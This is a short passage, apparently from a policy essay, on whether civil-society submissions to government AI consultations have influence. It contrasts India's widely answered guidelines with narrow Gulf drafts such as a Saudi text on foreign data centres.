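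Supporters of engagement also claim that some government consultations on AI draw fewer than ten submissions, so one careful letter could stand out. This is probably true somewhere, and a group could check by asking the ministry for the number before writing. But India's guidelines drew more than 2,500 submissions, and Ravindran's place on the committee mattered far more than any letter could. The claim is more believable for narrow technical texts with short deadlines, such as the Saudi draft on foreign data centres. Even then, a ministry can ignore every submission, and officials in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi may settle the text in private meetings before they publish a draft.
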